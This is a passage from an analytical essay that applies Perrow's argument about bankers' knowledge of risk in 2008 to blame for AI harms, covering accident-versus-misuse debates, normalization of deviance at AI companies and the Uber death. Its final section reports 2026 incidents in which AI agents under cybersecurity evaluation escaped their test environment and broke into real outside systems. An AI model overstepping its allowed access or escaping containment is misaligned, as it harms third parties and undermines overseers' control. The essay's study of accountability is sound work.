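Cheng and his co-authors tested what Wall Street believed by examining bankers' home purchases. A house is a large part of most people's wealth, and bonuses gave bankers no reason to overpay for one. So if people in the mortgage securities business expected a crash, they should have sold their houses, or at least avoided buying more.

Cheng and colleagues sampled 400 people from the attendee list of a securitisation industry conference held in Las Vegas in early 2006. Most were vice presidents, senior vice presidents or managing directors, and the researchers oversampled the firms most associated with the crisis. They compared this group with 400 analysts who covered large companies outside homebuilding and 400 lawyers who did not practise real estate law. They used public records to find each person's property transactions from 2000 to 2010.

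The securitisation managers did not leave the housing market early. In 2005 they sold about 2 homes per 100 homeowners without replacing them, compared with 4 for the analysts and 6 for the lawyers. That year, they bought 12 second or more expensive homes per 100 homeowners, compared with 7 for the analysts and 8 for the lawyers. After adjusting for age and for owning several homes, the difference in purchases between the managers and the analysts was statistically significant, but the difference between the managers and the lawyers was not. The gap between the managers and the analysts was larger in Southern California, where the bubble was bigger, than around New York.

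The managers' property portfolios also returned 4.5 percentage points less than the analysts' over the whole period, and 2.7 points of that gap came from the timing and location of their trades. Among the managers, the 161 who worked for issuers of securities did worse than the 239 who worked for investors. One would expect the opposite if the issuers' managers had known about risks that the investors' managers did not.

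Perhaps the managers simply had large bonuses and wanted nicer houses, but their purchases and sales suggest that they had expected the good years to last. They did not buy more cautiously relative to their incomes than the other groups did, and in 2007 and 2008 they sold many of the houses they had recently bought, especially if they had lost their jobs.

Cheng and his co-authors studied mid-level managers, while Perrow was writing about elites, so one could object that their evidence doesn't test his claim. They chose this group on purpose, arguing that such managers made many important decisions and were closer to the housing market than their bosses. They also point out that the emails deriding mortgage securities as garbage, which came out in later lawsuits, were mostly from the people who put CDOs together and rarely from top executives.

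Those emails are hard to reconcile with the idea that people at this level of Wall Street were simply ignorant. But a banker could think a particular security was garbage and still expect house prices to keep rising in the suburbs of New York. The housing data are evidence only about the second belief. Cheng and his co-authors acknowledge that their subjects were not subprime borrowers, and that the data don't show whether any of them were betting against housing in some other way. A few of the 400 people could also have known a great deal without noticeably changing the average.

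In an earlier draft, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012) found that real estate lawyers did better with their own homes than the securitisation managers did. The published paper leaves this comparison out. The result is preliminary, but it weakly suggests that an informed person outside Wall Street could have noticed something wrong.

### Risk officers and a business that was hard to leave

Research by the sociologist Kim Pernell and her colleagues complicates Stanton's suggestion that firms got into trouble by ignoring their risk officers. According to the University of Toronto, they examined the 157 largest American banks between 1995 and 2010. Banks with a chief risk officer were substantially more likely to use the riskiest kinds of derivatives, such as credit derivatives and privately traded swaps, but not more likely to use safer, traditional ones. JPMorgan, for instance, promoted a chief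 risk officer in 2002, and its credit derivatives grew more than twentyfold between then and 2008.

Pernell's explanation starts in the 1990s, when the economy was booming and risk managers were losing influence. They responded by presenting themselves as able to maximise "risk-adjusted returns", meaning profit relative to the risk taken. After a series of scandals, new federal rules in the early 2000s led banks to promote them, and they pursued the same goal in their new positions. Pernell also suggests that other managers became less careful about risk because it now seemed to be somebody else's job.

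A bank might have appointed a risk officer because it already planned to expand in derivatives, rather than expanding because of the appointment. Pernell also acknowledges that many Canadian banks appointed risk officers and got into much less trouble. But if she is right, it is harder to say who knew the risks. A chief executive who followed his risk officer's advice may have believed he was being careful. The risk officer knew the risks in detail and had professional reasons to think they were under control.

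Neil Fligstein's book *The Banks Did It* (2021) puts more emphasis on how banks made their money. According to Yue's (2022) review, Fligstein argues that the largest banks came to depend on mortgage securitisation for most of their profits. They made the loans, packaged them, sold the securities and sometimes bought them back as investments, funding all of this with cheaply borrowed money. Once this model proved profitable, rivals adopted it, and European banks copied the Americans. When the housing market slowed in 2006, the banks found it very hard to change course. They became desperate, made even riskier loans, and in some cases committed fraud.

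This account includes both explanations that Perrow set against each other. The banks imitated one another, as in the neoinstitutional explanation, but the largest and best connected had also persuaded the government to adopt the market rules they wanted. The account also suggests that what a banker knew could change over time. A banker who copied a profitable rival in 2003 may have had no idea of the danger, but he could hardly have missed it by the time he was approving fraudulent loans.

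It is less clear how far the banks were trapped. Yue points out that Goldman Sachs never sought closer ties to mortgage lenders, though four other large investment banks invested in the business, and that JPMorgan came through relatively intact. She asks whether the survivors were lucky or had better internal controls. If better controls saved them, other banks could probably have done the same.

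### Intent, recklessness, negligence or surprise

None of these studies suggests that senior bankers wanted a crash. Intent is an issue only in particular sales. Anyone who knowingly misstated a borrower's equity meant to mislead the buyer, even if he hoped the borrower would keep paying.

Recklessness is most plausible where someone with the power to act received a specific warning, as at Freddie Mac, though Syron's reasons are disputed even there. The pay data make recklessness more plausible at Bear Stearns and Lehman, but researchers have documented the bankers' motive there much better than their awareness of the risks.

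More of the senior people were probably negligent than reckless. Negligence fits executives who trusted AAA ratings that their own staff doubted, and a chief executive who did not know about a $78 billion exposure.

The scale of the fall in house prices clearly surprised many people, including most of the managers who bought second homes in 2005. But surprise was blameless only at firms that had taken proper precautions and suffered anyway.

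Perrow's premise that bankers knew the risks looks strongest for risks to clients. Some sellers very likely knew that mortgages were worse than the contracts stated, and some privately despised the securities they were putting together. The premise is weaker for risks to the bankers' own firms, because most chief executives kept their shares and lost heavily. There is hardly any evidence either way on whether bankers knew the risks to society. Studies of share sales or house purchases cannot show whether an executive ever considered that his firm's failure might bring down others, which is what Perrow most needs to show to blame the whole crisis on knowing behaviour.

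Perrow could still be right about a small number of powerful people, because averages over 95 chief executives or 400 managers would not reveal them. Showing that would take more cases like Freddie Mac's, with records of what a particular executive heard and how he responded.

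## Whether calling AI harms accidents excuses the firms responsible

Writers on AI used normal accident theory well before they argued about blame. Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, told regulators to treat such accidents in AI as inevitable. Machine-learning systems are opaque even to the people who run them, which makes them complex in Perrow's sense. Many, such as those used in high-frequency trading, are also tightly coupled because they act faster than a person can intervene. Maas inferred that many uses of AI may be more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation. He also expected few warnings, since it may be unclear what a near miss looks like in an opaque system.

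Maas allowed for exceptions. A court that uses an algorithm in sentencing has time to check the output before anyone acts on it. In healthcare and transport, everybody wants the system to be safe, so even rivals may share what they learn. Neither condition holds on a battlefield, where Maas feared that automated systems on opposing sides could set off a "flash war". His remedies, which resemble Perrow's, are looser coupling, less opacity, and more variety among the systems in use.

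Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, expected AI to have a normal accident eventually. They judged the AI of their day to be complex but not yet tightly coupled, and expected that to change as developers connected models to one another and to machines. If a language model controlled a car, for example, its errors would pass straight to the brakes. Asking the driver to confirm each operation would loosen the coupling. They also added two risk factors: AI is far easier to obtain than a reactor, and its accuracy is limited. They ruled out Perrow's most drastic remedy, abandoning the technology, because they thought too much of the economy's future depended on it. Their description of AI as a set of single-task tools is now outdated, but the general-purpose agents that replaced those tools fit their prediction of tighter coupling fairly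 well.

Neither paper pays much attention to Perrow's strict definition, which requires that everyone was trying hard to be safe. Maas expects developers near a deadline to leave small anomalies unreported, and competitors to rush out systems they have barely tested. A disaster with those causes would not meet the definition. Bianchi and his co-authors wrote that Chernobyl unfolded much as Perrow had outlined. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) is more accurate, noting that Perrow attributed it to serious managerial failures. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly requires anyone applying the theory to a particular AI system to describe the interactions that would cause the failure. Otherwise a company could call almost any failure a normal accident, and Maas already saw that accidents that are unforeseeable yet inevitable would be awkward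 for liability law.

Perrow's 2010 chapter would have been useful to these writers because it is about people who use a system to avoid blame. But Maas, Bianchi's group and the two 2026 papers discussed below cite only his work on normal accidents. Several of the arguments that follow resemble the chapter's but don't draw on it.

### Accident, misuse and structure

Safety researchers adopted "accident" as a category of AI risk partly because many people who hear that AI is dangerous imagine a villain using it. The researchers wanted a name for cases in which an AI does something its developers never wanted. Maas divided the field into "(ab)use" and "accident". In 2019 Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe proposed adding a structural perspective on how a technology changes everyone's situation. The technology might, for example, create a trade-off between safety and performance, or make a market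 look winner-take-all. Structural risk arises from such incentives and competition among many actors, without error or malice by any one of them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* similarly discusses arms races separately from accidents, misuse and misalignment.

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, define accidents in a way that favours developers, as unintentional failures that happen "despite developers having good intentions and following reasonable safety practices". One of their examples comes from OpenAI's work on GPT-2, an early language model. Someone accidentally reversed a sign in the model's reward formula, so it learned to write the most offensive text it could. The researchers were asleep during the training and found out only when it had finished.

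Grey and Segerie put companies that know about a harm and carry on in a separate category, "indifference". It includes the tobacco industry and Ford, which calculated that lawsuits over the Pinto's exploding fuel tank would cost less than a recall. Perrow alleged something similar about bankers.

On these definitions, calling a harm an accident largely clears the developer, and rightly so if the description is true. But the label is hard to apply. Grey and Segerie list inadequate testing as a cause of accidents, though a firm that tests inadequately may not be following reasonable safety practices. They also give *Challenger* as an example of an accident, but Perrow blamed it on large, avoidable mistakes. Choosing between "accident" and "indifference" requires finding out what the company knew, and a company under suspicion has every reason to call the harm an accident.

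In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2023) objected to dividing existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or something comparably permanent, into accidents and misuse. He argued that "accident" makes a disaster sound unpredictable when it would come from an obvious risk that people had not taken seriously enough. Of the developers he wrote, "They should have known better. Some of them almost certainly did." He thought "misuse" was wrong too, because almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit.

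That is nearly a definition of recklessness, and roughly how Perrow saw the financial elites. But Krueger prefers to call most of the risk structural, like climate change, whereas Perrow had complained that structural explanations neglect the people who make the decisions.

Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, made a similar point in reply. He wrote that people already assign blame when they call a product failure an "accident". For example, they call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner accidents, and they blame Boeing. "Structural" suggests to him that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger granted that this was a good point, but still worried that without the structural story, people would think developers only needed to be more careful and would overlook developers' incentives to be less careful.

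Steven Byrnes, also a safety researcher, did not see how the word "accident" absolved anyone, since people get blamed for accidents all the time. Someone who drives with his eyes closed on a dare and hits a shop has had an accident, and it is his fault. Byrnes also mentioned that the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island assigned plenty of blame. Olivier Coutu countered that road-safety specialists are abandoning "accident" because it suggests that nobody is at fault.

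People clearly use "accident" in both senses. Perrow's title is false in Byrnes's sense, because hardly anyone wanted the financial system to collapse, but it is a fair summary of the chapter in Krueger's. How far the word protects AI companies in practice depends on how juries, journalists and legislators understand it, and the participants had only anecdotes about that.

Rob Bensinger defended the distinction between accidental and intended harms. He argued that it is natural to ask whether developers intended a terrible outcome, and that the answer matters for prevention. If someone tries to use AI to become a dictator and loses control of it, he counted the result as an accident, because that person's plans no longer affect what happens. He also disliked the suggestion to speak of "recklessness" instead, because a researcher who does not feel reckless would conclude that the warning was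 meant for somebody else.

Bensinger is right that people need the distinction between accidents and misuse, but it is too coarse to settle blame. "Unintended" covers the reckless landlord, the negligent one and the blameless one. Seb Farquhar noticed this gap and placed negligent, unintended disasters between accident and misuse. Byrnes eventually agreed that the two categories do not cover everything. If two countries send AI systems to war and humanity dies in the crossfire, the systems may have done what their owners asked, and neither owner has to be a villain. Bensinger's worry about "recklessness" is also strongest before a disaster, when people can only go by their own feelings. Afterwards, investigators can look at what a developer read and signed.

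### Known hazards or gradual drift

Two papers from 2026 take different views of what investigators would find. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that famous disasters were not freak events, because people knew about the hazards beforehand and social, political and economic pressures kept organisations from acting. (AUC is a measure of how well a model performs, and the title adapts Ralph Nader's 1965 attack on the car industry.) At Silicon Valley Bank, for example, the risk department's test showed that rising interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds, and the department responded by changing core assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss, depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and the bank collapsed.

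Kroll and colleagues find the same habits in the technology industry. Frances Haugen, a former Meta employee, testified that the company ignored its own researchers' findings that Instagram harmed teenage girls' mental health. They also describe how responsibility disappears in AI development when so many people contribute that nobody seems answerable, or when the organisation comes to regard failures as inevitable and unpredictable. Borrowing Perrow's 1984 theory without his later qualifications risks encouraging that last view.

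They agree with Perrow that warnings existed and that money and power help explain why nobody acted on them, but they are much more charitable about motives. They recommend generally assuming that the people who operate and manage a system are acting in good faith on the information they have. They classify the 2008 crisis as "poor risk perception" and attribute it to irrational exuberance combined with new financial products that gave firms a reason and a means to understate and hide risk. Perrow would probably have agreed that firms hid risk but disputed that they perceived it poorly, since a banker has to perceive a risk to hide it.

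Their argument also relies heavily on the phrase "known beforehand". By their own account, knowledge of *Challenger*'s faulty seals was scattered across teams at NASA and its contractors. That shows the explosion was foreseeable, but not that the person who approved the launch understood the danger. The evidence about bankers had the same gap.

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, think that people in such organisations often do not understand the danger. Their central idea, normalization of deviance, comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan. It means that an organisation gradually comes to treat unsafe practice as normal because nothing has yet gone wrong. For years before the Challenger launch, engineers had seen hot gas erode the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters. Each time a shuttle came back safely, the damage looked more acceptable.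 By the night before the launch, the burden of proof had reversed, and engineers who feared that the cold would make the seals fail had to prove that flying was unsafe. Managers overruled them, sincerely believing that the launch was safe.

Barkett and colleagues contrast this with the "amoral calculator" model, in which decision-makers consciously weigh the costs and benefits of breaking a safety norm and go ahead when it pays. They regard that model as comforting, because it implies that removing the bad people would remove the problem. They argue that AI companies may drift towards failure without negligence or malice, through four mechanisms:

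- Competition makes safety work look like an obstacle, so those who urge caution have to prove their case.
- A model that passes its tests and causes no disaster makes the next release easier to approve.
- Safety findings do not reach, or do not sway, the people who decide on releases.
- The companies write, run and enforce many of the safety rules that are supposed to constrain them.

Perrow would have recognised the last of these. Barkett and his co-authors say that the organisations with most to gain from weak standards have the most influence over them, as Perrow said of banks. But their emphasis on sincere belief puts them closer to the neoinstitutional explanation he attacked, in which leaders are caught up in a culture like everyone else. He would have asked who created that culture and who profited from it.

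The case studies do not all support the gentler reading. Barkett and his co-authors write that Boeing's engineers knew the risks of the 737 MAX, and that the company's culture overrode their concerns under commercial pressure. Kroll and his co-authors say that business pressure led Boeing to suppress safety work, and that nobody told pilots about important differences between the new system and an earlier military version. Some of this may have been drift, but some of it sounds like calculation. Both can happen in one company, where engineers know the risks, managers have persuaded themselves that the risks are acceptable, and executives prefer not to ask. "Without negligence" also seems too generous, because failing to notice drift that a reasonable manager would have noticed is negligence.

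Barkett and his co-authors acknowledge that they have no proof of drift. Safety researchers have left AI companies in protest and the companies have revised their safety policies, but that could reflect either drift or organisations learning under difficult conditions. They suggest checking whether policy changes follow new information about safety, which would suggest learning, or moves by competitors, which would suggest drift. But Perrow's explanation would also predict that changes follow competitors' moves, so this test cannot separate drift from calculation. Doing so would require evidence from the companies' internal discussions of the changes.

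They also concede that AI companies are far more aware of these risks than NASA or Boeing were, and that some are among the most prominent people warning about them. This makes innocent drift harder to believe, since a company that has published essays on how AI could go catastrophically wrong can hardly claim later that it never considered the possibility. But general awareness is weaker evidence than a specific warning, as it was with the bankers. A chief executive may also think the risk is justified because a less careful rival would otherwise develop the technology first. He is not reckless if he is right, but he may be if he merely finds the argument convenient, and it is hard for outsiders to tell which is true.

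### The Uber death

In March 2018 an Uber test car operating in automated mode killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Macrae, who studies failures in autonomous systems, describes her as a pedestrian crossing the road with a bicycle. The automated system failed to recognise her, and so did the safety driver, who was supposed to take over if the system made a mistake. Perrow's argument about the 2008 financial crisis suggests that we should ask who knew of the danger, who chose to take the risk, who gained and who was harmed.

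Specialists certainly knew of the danger. Kroll and his co-authors cite research from 1983 explaining that people make poor backups for automation because, when they are not actively in control, they become complacent and lose track of what is happening. They say the video from inside the car revealed gaps in the driver's capacity to act as a backup. A company that tests automated cars on public roads ought to know this research, so ignorance of it would point to negligence. Calling Uber reckless would require evidence that particular managers had recognised the danger in their own programme and carried on without good reason.

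Uber decided to test on public roads and to rely on a human backup, while the driver controlled only how well she did a job that people are known to do badly. Uber also stood to gain most if the technology worked. The driver earned a wage, and the woman who died gained nothing and had not agreed to take part.

Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. According to MIT Technology Review, headlines blamed Uber at first, but the story shifted within days. The researcher M. C. Elish calls this pattern a "moral crumple zone". The nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. Elish also applied the idea to Three Mile Island, where the reactor's manufacturer blamed the men in the control room.

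The driver may have been negligent even if the company was too. Calling the death an accident did not stop prosecutors from charging someone, which supports Byrnes. But it can direct attention to the last person who might have prevented the harm, and away from those who decided that everything should depend on that person. Maas had warned about this a month before the crash, when he told regulators that a human in the loop may only be there to take the blame.

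### The 2026 testing incidents

Some recent cases have no safety driver to blame. Barkett and his co-authors cite OpenAI's report on a July 2026 incident in which AI agents under evaluation escaped their test environment and compromised another organisation's live systems. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

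That verdict may describe the models fairly, but a court cannot charge a model with recklessness. An AIhub essay argues that "autonomous behavior" often serves as a "terminal explanation", one that seems to account for a failure without identifying anybody responsible. People chose what the system was allowed to do, how to train it and where to run it. Anthropic did not leave people out entirely in its account, since it disclosed the misconfiguration. A company determined to shift the blame to its models would probably have disclosed less.

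Perrow's questions about these incidents have only partial answers. Anthropic must have known that its models might be able to break into systems, because the tests existed to measure that. It is less clear whether anyone knew that the connection was open. Someone set up the tests, and someone decided how much checking they needed. Both the company and the public benefit from learning what the models can do, so the testing had a better justification than most subprime lending. That benefit does not justify skipping a check on the connection, if that is what happened.

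A company's published assessment of its own conduct cannot establish what individual employees believed. A configuration error would be blameless if careful checks had missed it and negligent if nobody had checked. Showing recklessness would require evidence such as a manager having read an engineer's warning about the connection and run the tests anyway. Evidence of drift might be a series of earlier tests with equally loose checks that had ended without harm.
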